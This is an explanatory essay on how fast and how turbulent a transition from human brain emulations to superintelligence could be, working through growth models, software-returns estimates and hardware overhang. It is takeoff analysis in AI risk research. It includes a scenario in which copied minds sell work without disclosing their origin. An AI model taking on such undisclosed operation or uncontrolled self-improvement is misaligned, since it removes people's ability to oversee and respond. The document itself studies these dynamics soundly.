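# From Emulated Human Minds to Superintelligence: What Could Slow the Transition or Make It Turbulent

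## What is a hard takeoff, and how could it start from emulated human minds?

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. No one has emulated a human brain. An emulation would be a human-level mind that its owner could copy like any other file and run faster on a faster machine. Some writers have therefore expected emulations to lead quickly to superintelligence, a system or organised group of systems that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They call the passage from roughly human-level machine minds to superintelligence a takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, which is too short a time for people and institutions to respond while it happens.

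### What an emulation needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the task of emulating a brain into three parts: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer.

The scan has to record which neuron connects to which in a particular brain, and through what kind of synapse (the junction where one cell signals to the next). In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes the method that many expect to work first. Technicians freeze the brain and record its cells and connections layer by layer, which destroys the original. The consensus at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report was that the scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. For a brain of about 1.4 litres, that is about 10²¹ points.

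A scan records the brain at a single moment, so the second requirement is a model of how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change as the person learns. How much detail the model needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a scale of eleven levels, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level between the fourth, where the model tracks the firing of individual neurons, and the sixth, where it also tracks concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. A few thought that the first emulations might have to include the states of proteins. Emulation is feasible only if there is some level of detail below which the small-scale chemistry stops mattering to the large-scale behaviour and a simple rule can replace it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation.

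Third, emulation requires a computer with enough memory to hold the model and enough processing power to run it at a useful speed, plus a simulated or robotic body and an environment for that body to sense.

The list does not include an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson emphasised this point in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he compared emulation to "porting" a program, or moving it to a new machine without rewriting it. A programmer can port software without knowing how it works, provided she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers who understood neurons and synapses could copy a mind without understanding its higher organisation.

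This has two opposing consequences for takeoff. First, emulation could arrive abruptly. A comment under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), compares it to stealing technology from an advanced civilisation that keeps its machines locked up nearby. Small improvements in lock-picking would yield nothing for years and then everything at once. Second, the people who own the first emulation may have little idea how to improve it.

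Chalmers discusses at length whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. The pace of a takeoff depends only on what the software can do, not on the answers to these questions.

### The debate since 1994

Hanson guessed in his essay that designing AI from scratch would be very hard, so computers as powerful as a brain would exist well before anyone could program them to think. Emulations would then come first. He expected a "sharp transition" in which copies multiplied as fast as factories could build hardware for them and wages fell steeply. He argued that delaying the technology would make the change more sudden, because the supporting technologies would be more mature when emulations arrived. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the engineering requirements for emulation and left the social consequences aside. Later that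 year Hanson debated those consequences with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and others. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson predicted in 2008 that dozens of groups would race to build an emulation, that the leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead, and that the world economy would then settle into a faster rate of growth, as it had after farming and industry. Shulman thought this forecast far too calm. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* argues that the first project to succeed could make millions of copies of its own engineers and set them to improving the emulation software. Yudkowsky was first inclined to see emulations as people in silicon, "more of the same but faster". His reaction changed because Hanson forecast that engineers would quickly make emulations several orders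 of magnitude cheaper to run. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could cut the cost of running a mind a thousandfold without driving it insane could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the savings would come from removing needless detail from the first, over-faithful emulations, which requires much less insight into how the mind works than making it smarter would.

In 2026 AI is far ahead of brain emulation, the reverse of the order that Hanson assumed.

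### Hard, soft and turbulent

Writers classify takeoffs by how long they last, but they draw the boundaries differently. According to the reading group's *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Here, a hard takeoff means one that lasts days to months, which covers Bostrom's fast category and the quick end of his moderate one. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades, long enough for governments, firms and ordinary people to see what is happening and respond.

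Some definitions of a hard takeoff include more than speed. The entry *AI takeoff* on the forum LessWrong describes it as fast, abrupt and local, where "local" means that the jump happens in one place and leaves everyone else behind. Speed and locality are better treated separately, because a takeoff could be fast everywhere at once, or one group could slowly gain a decisive lead.

The length of a takeoff also doesn't measure how even it is. A takeoff is turbulent if its pace is irregular, with stalls, jumps and conflicts, and if it reaches different groups at different times. Two invented timelines show that turbulence is separate from speed.

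In the first scenario, a firm runs the first emulation in year 0, at a cost no employer would pay. In year 3 the cost drops below an engineer's salary. Within four months the firm has a million copies at work, and wages in its industry collapse. The government bans copying in year 4. For six years almost nothing happens in that country, while a rival state secretly builds an emulated workforce. The rival reveals it in year 10. Sabotage of data centres follows, then a treaty, then a long chip shortage. Superintelligence arrives in year 20.

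In the second timeline, the ability of the emulated workforce doubles every month for eight months. Every large country has a licence to the same software, and nobody is ever more than two weeks ahead. The world goes from human-level emulations to superintelligence without a stall or a fight.

The first takeoff is slow and turbulent. The second is fast and smooth, and it is also hard because few legislatures could draft and pass a major law in eight months. But a slow takeoff can also include changes too fast for anyone to respond to. The first took twenty years, yet the engineers who lost their livelihoods had only four months' warning.

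### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

The classic argument for an explosive takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design its own superior. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as steps from human-level AI, to AI beyond the most intelligent human, to superintelligence. An emulation supplies only the first step, because it is only as intelligent as the person whose brain was scanned. Good's argument requires a machine more intelligent than its makers, so an emulation would need some further source of ability before the argument applied.

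Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* compares to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any one of them. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

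Emulation offers the first two with little extra effort, given enough hardware, but they are not interchangeable. Someone who thinks ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time (as long as the network keeps up), whereas ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one. More minds help when a job splits into parts, but keeping one another informed takes time and effort. Companies and governments, which are collective intelligences of a kind, often react more slowly than the people in them.

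Research output may also not grow in proportion to the number of researchers. A commenter under the same summary, using four lists of significant advances, reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, while others replied that early scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figure deserves little weight, because the data were unpublished and the choice of "significant" advances is partly subjective. Still, either explanation would mean that a million copied researchers achieve much less than a million times what one researcher does.

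Making emulated minds better, rather than faster or more numerous, requires changing the emulation itself. A mind's upgradeability is how far such changes can raise its abilities. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time produce the others, so fast or numerous minds would eventually work out how to build better ones. He may be right, but that could take anywhere from a week to a century.

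Whether emulated minds would count as superintelligent also depends on the definition. Chalmers does not count speed alone as a gain in intelligence, and he reserves "superintelligence" for systems at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A hundred million fast copies of good engineers would fall short of that, though they might well qualify under the broader definition, which includes organised groups. They could transform the world whether or not they qualify.

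### Effort divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom offers a simple relation for thinking about the pace of all this. In the form that *Superintelligence 6* gives it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power, O, is the effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance, R, is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount of effort. The relation is true by definition, and since nobody has an agreed unit of intelligence it cannot yield a date. Its use is in showing what an explosion would require.

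While outsiders supply a constant effort and recalcitrance stays level, intelligence rises in a straight line. Things change at what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. From then on effort grows along with intelligence, say as O = cI for some constant c, and everything turns on what recalcitrance does:

- If R stays constant, then dI/dt = (c/R)I. Growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time.
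- If R rises in proportion to I, because each gain makes the next one harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth is a straight line again.
- If R falls as I rises, in inverse proportion, then dI/dt grows with the square of I, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In reality physical limits would intervene first.

Bostrom expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, to fall for a time once human-level emulations exist. Until then, progress depends on expensive scanning and image processing. Afterwards, programmers can work directly on the software, and people can try new ways of organising the emulated workers. He expects diminishing returns later. He also expects effort to rise as the field attracts more money and attention, and concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

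The summary and Hanson both express doubt about this argument as it applies to the period before the crossover. Most projects depend on the rest of the world for nearly everything they use. The summary estimates that if Google made its search engine 10% faster, its own staff would save about 0.05% of their working time, which is a very weak feedback loop. Emulations seem more likely to produce a strong one, since an emulated engineer can do most of what the original did at a desk. Even so, more effort does not reliably lead to faster progress. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy, which jumped around 1980, with several measures of how the technology improved, and finds surprisingly little connection. This is a single case from a field run by humans, but it is more evidence than Bostrom's argument has on this point.

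Three things could hold back a takeoff that began with emulations. The first is low upgradeability, which raises recalcitrance. If nobody can improve a copied mind without breaking it, emulations can only be made faster or more numerous. The second is a limit on how fast emulations can run, which caps effort. The third is friction, meaning anything in society or the physical economy that delays the effect of a technical advance. Friction can reduce effort and raise recalcitrance. A regulator who withholds approval keeps emulated workers idle, and a laboratory experiment that takes a year delays the next improvement however clever the experimenters are.

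A calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996, which Chalmers quotes, shows how much can depend on friction. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and the designers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that each new generation of chips also has to spend six months in a factory, however fast the designers think. The time between doublings then shrinks towards six months instead of zero, and the explosion becomes steady exponential growth. Progress would still be very fast, with twelve doublings in ten years leaving the designers running about four thousand times faster than at the start.

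## Could emulated researchers improve their own software fast enough to cause an explosion?

Yudkowsky's calculation was about computer chips, which take time to manufacture, but software improvements don't need to be manufactured. If emulated engineers found a way to run the same minds on half the hardware, their project could run twice as many engineers on the machines it already owned, and the larger team could look for further efficiency gains. Carl Shulman's 2008 case for a hard takeoff from emulations depends on this feedback loop.

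### When an engineer costs less to copy than to hire

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes a hypothetical billion-dollar project with thousands of scientists and engineers whose ability varies widely. At first, running an emulation costs more than employing a person, so people keep doing the research. The staff keep cutting that cost, and eventually an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one.

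From then on the project has little reason to recruit, because it can copy its best engineer instead of hiring an average one. If no copy knows a speciality, the project can run one at high speed until it learns the subject, then duplicate it. Only the supply of hardware, rather than of experts, then limits the research. Shulman thought that a government could run many millions of copies by handing over a large share of its country's server farms. In his scenario, a few thousand people were still making good progress when the cost of running a copy fell below a human wage, so he expected millions of copies of the best of them to make much more. Every gain in efficiency would then enlarge the workforce again by letting the same hardware run more copies.

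He described the loop with three quantities. The stock of research done so far, in researcher-years, is s. The project's hardware is h. The number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run is e, which rises as research accumulates. The workforce is h times e, and so

ds/dt = h·e(s)

Shulman did not say how e depends on s. The simplest choice is a power law, e = s^r, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as efficient. Economists who study AI research call r the returns to software research, and much of the current debate is about whether it is above or below 1.

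With units that make s, e and h all equal to 1 at the start, the solutions are:

- For r = 1/2, s = (1 + t/2)². Efficiency rises in a straight line, and each doubling of it takes twice as long as the one before.
- For r = 1, s = exp(t), which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.
- For r = 2, s = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1.

Suppose the project has used 10,000 researcher-years by the time emulated engineers become the cheaper option, and its hardware can run 10,000 of them. One unit of t is then a year. With r = 1/2, software efficiency doubles after two years, again after four more, and again after another eight. With r = 2, the first doubling takes three and a half months, the second takes two and a half, and the equation breaks down within the year.

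### What more hardware would change

Shulman's equation doesn't support his claim that the amount of hardware decides the outcome. He wrote that self-improvement slows to a crawl with too little hardware and explodes immediately with ten times the amount needed for steady doubling. But hardware only multiplies the right-hand side of the equation, so having ten times as much makes software improve along the same curve ten times as fast, and the shape of that curve depends only on r.

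The time needed for a thousandfold gain in efficiency shows both effects:

| r | Hardware for 10,000 researchers at the start | For 100,000 | For 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2,000 years | 200 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 8 months | 2.5 days |
| 2 | 11.6 months | 5 weeks | 8.5 hours |

Still, the last column gives his conclusion considerable support. He was imagining an increase from thousands of staff to many millions, a factor of a thousand or more. At r = 1/2, progress slows down from the first day, but a project with that much hardware would still gain a factor of a thousand in two years, which anyone watching would call an explosion. If the total possible efficiency gain is limited, the size of the workforce may matter more than whether progress speeds up or slows down.

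For hardware to change the shape as well, the equation needs another term, such as one for lost knowledge. Suppose that a tenth of the project's knowledge goes out of date each year, perhaps because new chips make old shortcuts useless, and that r is 2, so that ds/dt = h·s² − 0.1s. With hardware for 500 emulated researchers, the project loses knowledge faster than it gains it, which corresponds to the crawl that Shulman described. With hardware for 5,000, efficiency goes to infinity in a little over two years, which corresponds to his explosion.

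Revenue could also cause an explosion. Shulman imagined emulations writing books, music and computer games to sell online without saying who made them. If the project spends the proceeds on hardware, h grows along with s and the exponents add. With r = 1/2 and hardware growing as s^0.6, the right-hand side grows as s^1.1, which is explosive even though the software returns alone are not. This depends on how fast the project can sell the work and buy the machines.

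### When the easy savings run out

Shulman was answering a post by Hanson, who had already given the main reason to expect the loop to fade. Hanson thought that after the first large savings, further ones would "quickly get hard to find". A few key insights would bring large gains, but most of the remaining gains would come from many small improvements. In the equation, r would start high and then drop, or e would have a ceiling, which would stop the growth regardless of r's earlier value.

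Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. The example is weaker evidence against an explosion started by emulations than against one started by a small software company, because an emulation project could create that large community, while Engelbart's tools only made a few people somewhat more productive.

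Shulman accepted that returns diminish, but replied that when emulated engineers first become cheaper than human ones, only thousands of humans will still have been making substantial progress, because that progress is what brought the cost down so far. This shows that further savings are possible at that point, but not how large they are. Suppose the first emulation costs ten thousand times more to run than it needs to, and a thousand times more than an engineer's salary. By the time copying is cheaper than hiring, the project has used up three of the four orders of magnitude, and only a factor of ten remains for the explosion. If the first emulation costs only ten times an engineer's salary, a factor of a thousand remains, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

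Shulman's second answer, in the comments on Hanson's post, was that the emulated researchers could do more than improve emulation software. They could study the emulations to learn how human minds work, then use that knowledge to write a superhuman AI from scratch. He asked whether Hanson really thought that a million copies of a skilled researcher, running a thousand times faster than people, would be unable to do this within a month. Hanson, who had worked in AI, expected those problems to be "very hard to crack", although he thought that a society made enormously wealthy by emulations might solve them.

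### A version built on data from AI research

The best-developed successor to Shulman's model is about AI and uses estimates from real research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the moment when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This workforce is close to Shulman's workforce of copied engineers. Like Shulman, they hold computing power constant from then on.

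In their model, software improves at a rate that depends on the research going into it and on how good the software already is. Three things separate this from Shulman's equation:

- Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Doubling the research input multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.
- Research needs experiments as well as thought. The two count equally, and since computing power is fixed, so is the amount of it available for experiments.
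- Software has a ceiling. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero and progress stops.

Because of duplicated work and the need for experiments, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by a factor of only 2^0.3, or 1.23. Extra hardware to run more copies therefore helps much less than it otherwise would. Ten times as many copied researchers would only double the pace, and a thousand times as many would raise it eightfold. The figures in the last column of the table above don't include these losses.

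The length of each doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is the 0.3 just mentioned. Shulman's equation with a power law is the special case where p is 1 and there is no ceiling. As in his model, progress accelerates only while r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is 1.2 when the explosion begins, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. This very gentle acceleration turns into a slowdown after a few orders of magnitude, as r falls towards zero. Most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump in pace. They estimate that the new workforce would make software progress 8 times faster than in 2020–2024 as soon as it arrived, with a range from 2 to 32. They also assume that software has been responsible for half of all AI progress. Even without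 acceleration, software progress at 8 times its old pace would therefore deliver four years' worth of AI progress in a year.

After running the model many times with values from these ranges, they concluded that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, but was unlikely (about 20%) to fit ten years of progress into one. They ruled out thirty years of progress in one year unless researchers found a completely new approach. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The model also leaves out any pause for people to check what is happening.

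### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks advocates of an intelligence explosion have never justified the growth they assume. He considers the claim extraordinary and asks for correspondingly strong evidence, which suggestive scenarios do not provide.

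Thorstad's standard is reasonable, but it matters more for some claims than for others. Three years of progress in one year is a large acceleration, but it doesn't require growth to stay explosive across many orders of magnitude. A takeoff from human-level emulations to superintelligence within months requires more, so the standard matters more for that claim.

His most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In computer chips, his example closest to AI, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. He adds that a problem runs out of easy discoveries no matter how good the researchers are.

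All of this is true, and the models already include it. An explosion depends on whether each round of discoveries enlarges the workforce by more than the next round needs. Thorstad's own figures for chips suggest that it sometimes does. Forty-three years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings. If productivity fell eighteenfold and the pace held steady, research effort must have grown eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of roughly 5. This number should not be applied to software, and chip-making also needed vast amounts of capital. But it shows that r can be far above 1 even when research productivity falls steeply.

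Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can speed up at most tenfold. In software research, the obvious bottleneck is experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their results range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how they set up the equation. If there is no substitution, a million emulated researchers would be waiting for the same few test results as a thousand, and there would be no explosion however high r was. Davidson and Houlden assume a degree of substitution between these extremes.

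There are two partial replies. First, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, notes that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more and more of them. Second, AI researchers whose views Davidson and Houlden cite thought they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This is the opinion of people who had never tried it, but it doesn't suggest a hard limit. Even a tenfold limit on the speed-up would allow ten years of progress in one year.

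Thorstad next lists physical constraints. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and chip factories cost billions. These constraints would stop a takeoff that needs ever better chips. They would hinder Shulman's loop much less because it uses existing chips, though they help limit how far it can go.

His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord has a good answer to the chess example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ord explains that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and nobody has agreed on a scale for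 intelligence.

Shulman's loop avoids the difficulty in any case, because its measure is the number of researchers, not their intelligence. It therefore shows less than its name suggests. It ends with an enormous number of engineers, each about as able as the person who was scanned. Ord calls this kind of growth a labour explosion.

Bostrom suggested that engineers could improve on the first emulation by simplifying it or scanning more people. Thorstad grants that such improvements might come quickly, but he says nobody has given a reason to expect them to be powerful and lasting enough to produce superintelligence. Hanson agrees, and nobody has yet supplied such a reason.

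### What is r?

For AI software there are now several estimates. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reported some early ones, including a figure for computer chess, where programmers have unusually good records of progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added estimates for other kinds of AI. The newest comes from Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also gathers the earlier figures together:

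| What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Cost of running AI at a fixed standard | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

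Most of the central values are a little above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on both research effort and results are very imperfect, and argue that researchers would learn more from experiments than from further analysis of old records.

Tadepalli's method is the easiest to follow. AI software efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the two growth rates (in logarithms) is 1.07. The efficiency figure is the weaker of the two inputs. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten, and Tadepalli finds that this alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would happen. An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations, though he declines to treat that figure as a probability. It happens in none of the fifth of simulations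 with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The lowest of those estimates deserves more weight than the average gives it. It comes from researchers who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations and found that nearly all the gain from 2012 to 2023 came from changes that help only as computing power increases. The remaining changes made AI about 2.6 times more efficient over the whole period. A software explosion by definition happens on a fixed stock of hardware, so these remaining changes may be the relevant ones, which would put r at about 0.1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured gain, and that better training data may explain most software progress. However, it also argues that some analyses of the software explosion have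 used estimates that were too conservative.

The second condition for an explosion in Tadepalli's model is that the share of research tasks AI can do grows quickly enough. Otherwise, the work that only people can do holds back the rest. On current trends AI meets this condition comfortably, and efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Emulations would come close to meeting the second condition on arrival, since an emulated engineer could do almost any desk work that the original could. They would still have to meet the condition on efficiency.

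### From AI software to emulation software

No emulations exist, so there are no data on the returns to research on them. The nearest substitutes are the figures for AI, but the way Davidson and Houlden reached their estimate shows how misleading these can be. They began with a figure of 1.4 from computer vision. They doubled it because a more efficient training method also lets a company train a more capable model, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after training, such as better prompting. Then they lowered it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures.

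An emulation project could not count on either of the increases. Making an emulated engineer more efficient means it costs less to run, but it doesn't improve the engineer's work unless someone also learns how to upgrade the mind. Without those two increases, the same adjustments give about 0.6 even before the last reduction, and growth would slow with every doubling.

Early returns, though, could be much higher than that, because removing the needless detail that Hanson expected in the first emulations may be easier than anything left to do in AI software. The most likely pattern is therefore a burst of easy savings followed by a sharp slowdown, which is roughly what Hanson predicted. How much the burst achieves depends on how many savings are left when copying an emulation becomes cheaper than hiring a person, and on how quickly engineers can find and test them.

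Testing sets a minimum time for each round of improvement, as the factory did in Yudkowsky's calculation, because after every shortcut someone has to run the altered mind for long enough to notice whether it is going mad. Rounds that each bring the same percentage gain would therefore produce fast exponential growth, not infinite growth in a finite time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the rounds of any such loop can get arbitrarily short. If each round took a week and saved enough computing power to run 10% more engineers, the workforce would double about every seven weeks. If software improvements could cut the computing power needed per engineer by a factor of 100 in total, the project would use them up in eleven months.

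## Would the first emulations arrive to find spare computing power?

Shulman's feedback loop needs a large emulated workforce from the start. When he wrote that a government could run many millions of copies, he assumed that enough server farms would exist by the time the first emulation worked. This would be a hardware overhang, meaning that when the first human-level mind is made, there is already more computing power than one such mind needs.

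Whether there will be an overhang of computing power depends on which of the three requirements for emulation arrives last: the scan, the brain model or a big enough computer. If the computer comes last, researchers will start the first emulation as soon as anyone can afford to run it, and no computing power will be left for a second. If they are instead waiting for a better scanner or a discovery in neuroscience, hardware will keep getting cheaper, and once they have what they need, they can run as many copies as the existing machines will hold.

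### One copy or three million

Suppose the hardware to run one emulation at human speed costs $1 billion in 2040, this price halves every two years, and all the world's computers are always worth $1 trillion in total.

In an example where hardware is the last requirement to be met, a project with $1 billion starts a single emulation in 2040. Even if all the world's computers were used, they could run only 1,000. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, takes $1 million as roughly the price at which emulations start to compete with human workers. In this example, the price does not fall to that level until 2060.

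Now suppose neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, and the crucial discovery comes in 2070. By then the price per emulation has halved fifteen times, to about $30,000. The same $1 billion pays for 33,000 emulations, and a tenth of the world's computers would run 3.3 million.

In Shulman's equation, with r = 1 and 10,000 researcher-years of earlier work, 3.3 million emulated researchers would make the software a thousand times more efficient in about eight days. Duplicated work and slow experiments would make this take considerably longer. But the single emulation of 2040 would add almost nothing to its builders' work.

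An overhang also means that more of the possible software savings remain to be made during the explosion, because the first emulation, at $30,000, is already cheaper than an engineer.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, turned this reasoning into a claim about dates. They were writing mainly about AI, and began with an argument that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others had made in various forms. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) gives it as follows:

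1. By about 2040, computers as powerful as a human brain will be cheap.
2. Within 30 years of that, programmers will have used such computers to build human-level AI.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

An explosion would then follow by 2070. Sandberg found the first premise pretty plausible and the third moderately so. Critics usually attack the second, since people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program it. He and Shulman looked at how much hardware had helped in areas such as chess and computer vision, and found that it was often only weakly linked to progress. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for one year would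 probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

Their own argument does not depend on who is right about the second premise. It assumes that a human-level AI becomes more effective with more hardware, because its owner can run it faster, make it bigger or copy it. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and any explosion will at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software limits AI, there will have been enough hardware long before the first such system, and the explosion can be sudden. So someone who thinks the software is easy should expect an early, gradual takeoff, while someone who thinks it is hard should expect a late, sharp one. Sandberg thought it was difficult to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff.

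In the same post he suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience, so that emulation would arrive while hardware was still scarce. He also saw that if the neuroscience stalled, emulation would arrive late and have its own hardware overhang.

The argument depends on hardware improving until the discovery comes. If chips stopped getting cheaper in 2045 and the discovery happened in 2070, a dollar would buy little more computing power then than in 2045.

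### Sandberg's simulation

Four years later Sandberg built a model of when emulation might arrive. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that he drew each uncertain quantity at random from a range of values, worked out the result, and repeated the process 100,000 times. The inputs were:

- **Computing power needed.** The necessary level of detail varied around detailed electrophysiology, meaning a close model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, which was near the consensus of the 2007 workshop.
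- **Budget.** A project could spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing, with each tenfold step equally likely.
- **Price of computing.** Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to historical data, so that progress eventually levelled off.
- **Scanning.** Serious work would start at some point in the next 30 years and take about ten more, give or take ten.
- **Neuroscience.** Work on turning scans into models would start at the same time, but with a standard deviation of 30 years in how long it took, because nobody can tell in advance how hard the problem is.

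In each run, emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. In the runs where it arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough.

Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million would run on the day the first one arrived. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, that number was between 0.001 and 1, as the budget limits guarantee. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it could be enormous. Results were most concentrated below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶.

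Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, and his model's hardware forecasts give good reason to doubt them. In the highest 5% of those forecasts, a dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10⁵² operations per second. He cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores its bits in single atoms. Even if the computer ran at that limit, a dollar would have to buy at least about three billion tonnes of it to match the forecast.

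He also ran the model with an older set of data on computing, and with hardware following a plain exponential curve instead of levelling off:

| Hardware forecast | Median arrival | Last piece to arrive | Emulations per $1 million on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | Often below 1,000, with a tail far into the billions |
| Older data | 2059 | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% | Similar, with a smaller tail |
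| Plain exponential | 2115 | Usually hardware | Few |

Sandberg wrote that his results were in many ways just his own guesses combined, so the exact dates matter little. The last row describes the late and smooth arrival that he had found hard to argue for in 2010. The exponential curve followed the slower long-run trend in computing, so hardware was the bottleneck for a century and there was little computing power to spare. In the main version, too, the runs in which hardware came last tended to be later than the others, so an early arrival was if anything more likely to be sharp. The 2010 rule took the progress of hardware as given and varied only the difficulty of the software. If hardware is also uncertain, we can infer little about the overhang from the date alone.

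Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This reasoning holds for any given path of hardware prices. If the price of computing halves every two years, achieving a neuroscience breakthrough ten years earlier cuts the number of copies that a fixed budget can run by a factor of 32. Bringing emulation forward by building cheaper chips would not have this effect, so the rule that sooner is safer works better as advice about what to speed up.

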